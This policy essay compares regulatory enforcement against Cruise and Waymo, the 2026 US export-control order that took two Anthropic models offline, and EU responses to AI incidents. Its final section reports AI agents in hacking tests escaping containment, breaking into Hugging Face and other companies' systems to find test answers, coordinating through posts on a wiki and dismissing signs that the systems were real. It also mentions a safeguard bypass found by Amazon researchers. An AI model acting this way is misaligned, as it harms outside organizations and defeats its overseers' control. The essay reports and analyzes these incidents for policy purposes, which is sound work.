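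Cruise had to stop first and could argue afterwards, an order that suits a regulator well. Two days after the suspension order, the company also halted its driverless cars in every other city. By contrast, after the FDA moved to disqualify James Wilson, the case went on for more than four years without a decision.

### Three penalties and a closed business

Three other agencies later penalized Cruise for what it had left out or misreported.

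| Agency | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding details of the crash |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1,500,000 | Crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report in a federal investigation |
| Total | | $2,112,500 | |

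The federal safety regulator also imposed stricter reporting requirements on Cruise for at least two years. The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution if Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance.

The three penalties were tiny for a company of Cruise's size. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on it since 2016. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. At that rate, the three penalties together equaled less than 19 hours of spending on Cruise.

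The halt cost far more than the penalties, though the exact amount is unknown. More than 13 months passed between the suspension and GM's announcement. At $1 billion a year, running Cruise for that long would have cost over $1.1 billion, more than 500 times the penalties. GM would have spent much of this on development anyway, but it got no driverless service in California for the money. Cruise also laid off about a quarter of its employees within two months of the suspension.

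It is not clear that misleading the DMV destroyed Cruise's $10 billion business. GM said it closed Cruise because of the time and money needed to expand and because competition was growing. Cruise had been losing money long before the crash, and the DMV might have suspended it over the dragging even if Cruise had been open from the start. The suspension surely made things worse, because it kept Cruise out of its main market while its rival Waymo was growing there, but it is impossible to say how much worse.

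Judging by the three penalties alone, a company would have good reason to hide a crash that threatened its permit. But the DMV treats misrepresentation as grounds for suspension in itself, which is the stronger deterrent.

Cruise never regained its driverless permits, so it had no chance to mislead the DMV about a driverless service again. Its record shows the effect of exclusion rather than deterrence, as do the records of most of the investigators in the FDA's follow-up study.

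### Smaller penalties and a repeat at Waymo

The DMV had been worried about Cruise before the crash. In August 2023, days after the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It did not want to go that far, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. Until then it had taken formal action against only one permit holder, Pony.ai, whose test car had hit a road divider and a sign in 2021.

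Regulations that the DMV proposed in April 2025 and adopted on April 28, 2026 give it intermediate options. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The DMV can also restrict a company's hours or require it to put a person back in the car. None of these options is a fine, and a company can ask the DMV to lift the restrictions by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

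The DMV will also receive more information. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can demand information about other problems, including operations without a permit, and can act against a company that doesn't reply. Companies must now report when a car gets stuck in traffic, incidents the DMV used to learn about from social media and the news.

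The new rules also no longer require companies to report each time the self-driving system disengages. Critics had warned that a company could improve its numbers by making the system slower to hand over control, which might make the car more dangerous. An AI regulator that counted safety interventions could create the same incentive.

The new powers were soon tested. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, 2026, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, though the order became public only on November 17. Waymo could still carry passengers on other streets and test on freeways with a person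 behind the wheel.

Waymo was working within its permit, so this was a repeated safety failure rather than an overreach. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May after similar incursions, and its federal recall report in June described more than a dozen of them. It updated its software and returned to freeways in late July, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Three and a half months later, its cars were in a construction zone again.

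Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with its own recall report. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), a DMV spokesman said the incidents happened despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Other accounts describe the May halt as Waymo's own decision, so it is unclear how much the DMV had ordered. Waymo returned to the freeways before it had solved the problem. To return again, it must satisfy the DMV that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV gave no date for a decision.

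A smaller penalty can deter more if the regulator is readier to use it. If a full suspension cost a company $100 million, but the DMV was willing to impose one after only 2 percent of serious incidents, the expected penalty would be $2 million per incident. If a freeway ban cost $10 million and the DMV imposed it half the time, the expected penalty would be $5 million. The DMV acted within a week of the Burlingame incident, perhaps because it could do so without stranding everyone who relied on Waymo in the city. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

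### How a car differs from a model

Uber and Cruise operated on public streets. Anyone in San Francisco could film Uber's cars, and the DMV knew how many there were and where they were registered. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, trains its models in a data center, where an outsider may see the building and estimate its power supply but could hardly tell a permitted training run from one three times as large.

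A car is also easy to stop. Police can impound it, and under a 2024 California law, emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off about as quickly as Uber parked its fleet, but it can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

Location also matters less for an AI model than for a driverless car. Uber had to put its cars in San Francisco to carry passengers there, but an AI company can train a model in Arizona or abroad and serve San Francisco over the internet. Its cost of moving, *M*, would therefore be low unless the law applied wherever the company had customers.

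Even so, the DMV depended on Cruise to report that its car had moved 20 feet on a public street. The DMV found out only because another agency knew. Records of how a developer trained or tested an AI model may exist only on the developer's own computers, so a regulator could not count on a second agency to correct a misleading account.

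## The 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models by imposing a licence requirement three days after their release. The models stayed offline for 18 days. California could suspend Cruise because Cruise needed the state's permit to run its cars, but Anthropic had needed no permit to release its models. It had therefore not exceeded a permission, and the government published no finding that it had broken a duty.

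### From release to withdrawal

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

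The order states that nothing in its section on these models authorizes mandatory licensing. But it also leaves intact any power that agencies already had under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, before the framework existed. Both run on the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that look for weaknesses in software to repair them.

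Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. CEPA, a think tank, went further and called the model "reviewed and cleared by the government", but no US law required clearance, so the tests were not a permit.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", the company would need a licence before it gave any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire,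 Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Open to the public | Open to Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Offline | Offline |
| June 26 | Offline | Open to more than 100 approved US institutions |
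| July 1 | Open to the public | Open to approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

### What worried the government

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, a serious bypass could have given the public abilities that Anthropic was reserving for vetted defenders.

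Anthropic maintained that this bypass was not serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including one of Anthropic's own and two from competitors, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration code. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government has not published a test that contradicts the company's findings.

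Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He refused to confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Anthropic reported that researchers from this center had tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards might still be too weak for a model this capable. People outside the government can't judge whether they were without seeing the evaluation.

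The administration also objected to Anthropic's behavior. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its June 12 statement, and complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. Even if Anthropic did refuse a request, that would not in itself have broken a rule.

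The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users were deliberately given fewer safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described a separate concern that Anthropic had shared Mythos with partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A limit on foreign access makes much more sense as a response to that concern.

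### Whether using a model is an export

Under export-control law, Commerce can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company a private "is informed" letter, telling it that a particular kind of transaction now requires a licence. Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

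Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

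Mayer Brown, a law firm, called the order unprecedented. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. People who use Fable over the internet send questions and get answers, but never receive the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

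The military-intelligence rule was a particularly poor fit for Lutnick's order. The rule concerns users in a short list of countries, but the order applied to nearly every foreigner, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence.

The government's best argument probably involves distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory with enough access can copy a model's abilities this way, giving it access starts to resemble handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic,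 calling the legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky".

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on June 23. The startup makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

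Commerce can therefore try the same theory again. A short suspension is hard to challenge, because the people it harms have little reason to keep paying lawyers once it ends. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but he said that "is informed" letters like this one do not need their sign-off.

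### What Anthropic agreed to

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved institutions, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

In the June 30 letter, Lutnick noted three commitments by Anthropic. The company would search for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with officials on standards and protocols for its present and later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane observed that the letter sets no criteria for reinstating the requirement and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.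 The detailed terms are not public.

Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its own staff help the testers. It also promised to report significant bypasses quickly, provide computing power for joint research and work towards a common security standard for the industry.

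Unlike on June 9, Anthropic has now made promises that it could break, and the government has said how it might respond. But because the terms are unpublished, outsiders would struggle to tell a real breach from the government changing its mind.

### OpenAI's limited release and the secret framework

On the day of the partial exemption for Mythos, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government had asked for the limit. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that the group consisted of around 20 organizations that the government had approved. OpenAI accepted this as a "short-term step" but did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

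By July 8 the administration had approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. But a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' AI releases, in a story reposted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That may be legally correct, since OpenAI did not need approval, but OpenAI still held back the public launch until the government agreed.

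The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline in early August but refused to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. The framework covers closed models, which developers do not let people download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risks" is clearly defined, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

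Companies that attended the White House meeting could not photograph the final document and were working largely from memory, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026). One source summarized the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". Companies that were not invited had even less information. In October, Adam Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished.

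The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a strange gap for a government worried about hacking. Officials who discover a problem with a closed model after its release can order the developer to switch it off, as they did with Fable. They cannot recall an open model, so reviewing open models before release would matter more.

### Why the government acted

Critics and defenders disagree about what the order was, but it may have been an emergency measure. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's fears some factual basis, even though the order went far beyond earlier practice. Théodore Christakis wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that it might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and one of the administration's harshest critics,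 conceded that the action "may have been legitimate". A government that learns of a possible way into a powerful hacking tool cannot spend months writing a regulation before it acts. But the US government has still not published its evidence, though it had 18 days to do so and has had months since.

Many commentators, including people who agree on little else about AI policy, instead saw the beginning of an unannounced licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had really created an involuntary approval regime, and that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to pass. Transformer, an AI policy publication, thought the government had wanted Fable offline for everyone and had used a rule about foreigners to achieve that.

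The best support for this reading is Kessler's reply to a congressman who asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler said developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose maker ignored the process in the executive order. Kessler controls exports, so describing the consequences of skipping the program made it hardly voluntary.

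A third possibility is that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the label violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's supporting record "slim."

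Lin's ruling makes the suspicion reasonable, but it covered actions by the president and the Pentagon in February and March. Commerce acted separately, under a different law, and allies of the administration denied any connection. The government also held back OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute. It asked OpenAI before the launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order afterwards. If the official who spoke to Axios was right, it had asked Anthropic first too.

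The licensing explanation fits the later events best, whatever officials were thinking on June 12. Neither an emergency response to one bypass nor a grudge against Anthropic would explain why the government chose GPT-5.6's first users. The emergency and licensing explanations could both be true, since officials may have acted in a hurry and then kept the power because they found it useful.

### A fast suspension with no published standard

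The order was effective at stopping the release. Anthropic complied the same day, whereas California's DMV needed a week to get Uber's cars off the road.

The order mostly harmed people who had nothing to do with the bypass. According to Anthropic, Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, and Legion had built a product on it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. Although the order was meant to improve cybersecurity, organizations that used Mythos to repair their software lost it for two weeks or more.

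The order's main weakness was that it left unclear what Anthropic had done wrong and what it had to fix. When OHRP suspended research at Johns Hopkins in 2001, it listed the failings and set conditions for restarting each study. The letter to Anthropic came with no specific findings, and the company had to learn what would satisfy Commerce through what Semafor called "intense, daily talks". Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Proposals for statutory licensing would require such a process.

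This affects what the order deters. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost a developer an amount *L*, and waiting for a government review would cost *D*. Let *a* be the chance of a withdrawal order if the developer skips the review, and *b* the chance if it waits. A developer that cares only about money will wait if

(*a* − *b*) × *L* > *D*.

If a withdrawal would cost $300 million, and the review would cut the chance of one from 10 percent to 2 percent, waiting for the review is worth up to $24 million. The developer would make the same calculation for a harmless model as for a dangerous one if it thought the government equally likely to object to both. With a published standard, the developer of a safe model could lower *a* by meeting it, and would have less need to wait. Under the secret framework, developers gain at least as much from staying on good terms with officials as from building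 better safeguards.

A review also does not reduce *b* to zero. US testers had examined Fable's safeguards before its launch, but the government still forced the model offline three days later. The executive order does not protect a developer that submits a model for review from receiving an export-control letter the following week.

### Whether later releases changed

The clearest change was at OpenAI. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.6 was launching in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The executive order of June 2 may also have had some influence, as OpenAI was already helping the government develop the framework. But OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse a request from a government that had just shut down a competitor's best models.

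The pressure seems to have lasted at least into August. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar (2026) wrote in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that executives considered it risky to skip the voluntary review, particularly if a safety problem emerged later. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. The order against one developer therefore seems to have influenced the others, much as a fine on one paper mill reduced violations at its neighbors.

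The mills, however, knew what their permits allowed, and researchers could count how often they exceeded them. In this case no developer had exceeded its authorization, so researchers could at most measure whether developers now release models with better safeguards. Anthropic improved Fable's safeguards against one known technique. The launch of GPT-5.6 was delayed, but the public doesn't know whether the government asked OpenAI to fix anything in the meantime.

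OpenAI has since released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. In September, after that release, Axios' sources still did not know how a developer should approach the government about a new model or who would review it.

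## The EU AI Act, state laws and the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

The US government took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 because it feared what people might do with them. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the computers of organizations that nobody had told them to attack. Neither company needed an oversight body's permission for the tests, so neither had exceeded an authorization. Both had duties under the EU's AI Act, but lawyers disagree about whether those duties apply during a test.

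### Which systems the models entered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet, but they gained access to it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. From July 10 the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and some private data. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June, copied private test data into a public dataset. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

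Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the next day the company linked its own models to the break-in. It disclosed this publicly on July 21. But OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the internet against the rules, and in early July the agents' activity disabled an internal service. The security team repaired the service without realizing what the agents had been doing. The tests then resumed, and the agents were online again by July 8.

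Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own tests on July 23 and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left them connected. It contacted the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

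A fourth break-in, from January, wasn't discovered until August because the first search had missed some of the records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

| Model under test | What it affected | Who found the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face's servers and some private data | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
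| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organizations' systems | Anthropic, in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of its data | Anthropic, in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious package, and a security company's database | Anthropic, in July |
| Anthropic's research model | One company's online application | Anthropic, in July |

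On July 20, OpenAI said it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In September, it confirmed that its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, which they used to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers had found the posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Google disclosed the same month that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

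### How far a developer answers for its model

The gene-therapy team at Penn knowingly exceeded its protocol when it infused an excluded patient two weeks after the FDA had refused to drop the exclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had set the limits of their tests themselves, and nothing suggests that anyone at either company wanted the models to break out.

A developer can be responsible for some of what its model does even if it didn't intend it. California's DMV suspended Cruise partly because its cars were unsafe, and did not have to show that anyone at the company intended a car to drag a pedestrian. A developer that tells a model to break into computers, and switches off the safeguards that would normally stop it, should expect trouble if the model gets online.

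Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that EU product liability law lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asked whether that defence should be enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it. The second approach is fairer because it holds developers responsible for something they control, the precautions they take. It would also give regulators a reason to treat the two companies differently.

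OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. Its staff had seen agents using the internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company restarted its tests only days after the outage. Anthropic reported no such warning, but it took about six months to discover that some of its tests were online. It conceded that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. A developer should remain responsible for its tests even when a contractor builds them. The FDA held James Wilson responsible for following the protocol because he was the trial's sponsor, although other doctors ran the study at Penn's hospital.

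Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

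If a model acted recklessly, its developer has to change how it trains the model as well as close the open connection, because a reckless model could cause damage through some other gap. In a simulated test that Anthropic built with no solution inside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. That is a clear improvement, but it suggests that a repeat remains possible if containment fails again. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because a model may behave differently in a simulation.

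OpenAI's agents had already got back online within days of the narrow July fix. A commentator in cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argued that patching one vulnerability is no longer enough, and that the test is whether a system gets back to the same state by another route. An overseer checking a corrective action plan would therefore need to test the repaired system as well as confirm that the company had fixed the original vulnerability.

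A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The law covers people who knowingly enter a system without permission, so a court may have to consider what OpenAI knew. Its staff did not know about the break-in at the time, but one agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Treating those words as the company's own knowledge would be a big step. A legal duty to contain dangerous models would avoid the need to prove what the company knew.

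### What the European Commission can do

Because the AI Act imposes duties and does not license training, the Commission has no permit to suspend. The duties on developers of models with systemic risk, which include protecting them from attack and reporting serious incidents "without undue delay", began in August 2025 for newer models, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It acts through its AI Office, whose powers WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, sets out:

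- It can request information and documents.
- It can obtain access to a model and evaluate it.
- It can require the developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk.
- In serious cases, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and a fine takes longer. An implementing regulation that took effect on August 10 covers how companies can respond in writing to preliminary findings and see the case file, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company can also face a fine for refusing corrective measures or giving incomplete information, so ignoring the early steps is risky.

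The power to withdraw a model is poorly suited to these incidents, because OpenAI's research model was never on the market and the company had deactivated and encrypted it by the end of July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down one model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators could restrict a model's access to the internet until the developer fixes the safety problems. Like California's ban on Waymo's driverless cars on freeways, this would stop the dangerous activity and let the rest of the business continue.

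Timing is another difficulty, because the attack on Hugging Face took place about three weeks before the Commission gained its powers. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something that happened in July, even if the duty already existed. That argument would be weaker if OpenAI had failed to reduce the risk since then or had given the AI Office incomplete answers.

### Four months of questions

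EU officials said at the end of July that both companies had briefed the Commission before publicly disclosing the incidents, according to a report carried by Euronext. By late September, the Commission had sent AI developers its first formal requests for information, asking how they secured their models, allowed outside testing and monitored the models after release.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies over the break-ins. The AI Office had sent them requests after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November the Commission had asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to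 Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, the Commission had not announced an investigation.

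The Commission spent four months asking questions, while California suspended Cruise 22 days after its crash. The Commission had less reason to hurry, because both companies had stopped the tests involved before its powers began. But OpenAI had already restarted its tests once without understanding what had gone wrong. An overseer with binding power over testing could have demanded an explanation before the tests resumed.

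The clearest sign of a broken duty comes from a different incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. Soares reported that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. OpenAI did file a report on the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web doubted that either deadline clearly applied to the wiki incident, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage.

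A clear reporting deadline still needs a defined starting point. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and, according to officials, told the Commission before its announcement the next day. That was very prompt if the clock started on July 20, but it was almost two months after OpenAI's staff first saw agents using the internet in late May. Companies will prefer the later starting date, and a rule that starts the clock only when a company fully understands an incident rewards slow investigation.

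Campaigners want the Commission to do more than ask questions. The Future Society, two other organizations and a group of researchers and legislators urged EU leaders to use every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on training compute. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers but needs more resources and political backing. Without them, fines can go uncollected, as happened with the FDA's fines for late trial results.

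### Whether the Act covers a test

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that its drafters hadn't imagined agents escaping. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service because the agent got out. Gori said the Act is product law, and its duties depend on a company placing a model on the market or putting it into service. OpenAI had done neither with the research model that caused most of the damage.

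A Commission official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, in remarks that Bot Mutiny reproduces. The Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

A second argument does not depend on the escape. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

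Neither argument fully covers a model that never reaches the market. A product's lifecycle can include its early tests, but a research model that the company never sells may not be a product. The virus comparison also slightly supports the critics, because laboratories that handle dangerous viruses usually work under containment rules written for them, while the EU exempted AI research from this law. A judge might well conclude that legislators should close the gap.

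The Commission has a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had begun releasing it before July, and Sol agents copied private data from Hugging Face into public view. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards than customers got, but it would be odd if a developer could escape its duties over a released model by removing the safeguards. Anthropic's position is harder to judge. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both became products, but Anthropic says it runs tests like these before release.

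*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers might not have to report future ones. An exemption that covered escapes during testing would be a serious weakness in the Act, because break-ins are most likely at that stage. Developers run these tests with the safeguards off, often on models more capable than any they sell.

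### The FTC's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to reports summarized by Bot Mutiny. The FTC has announced no findings.

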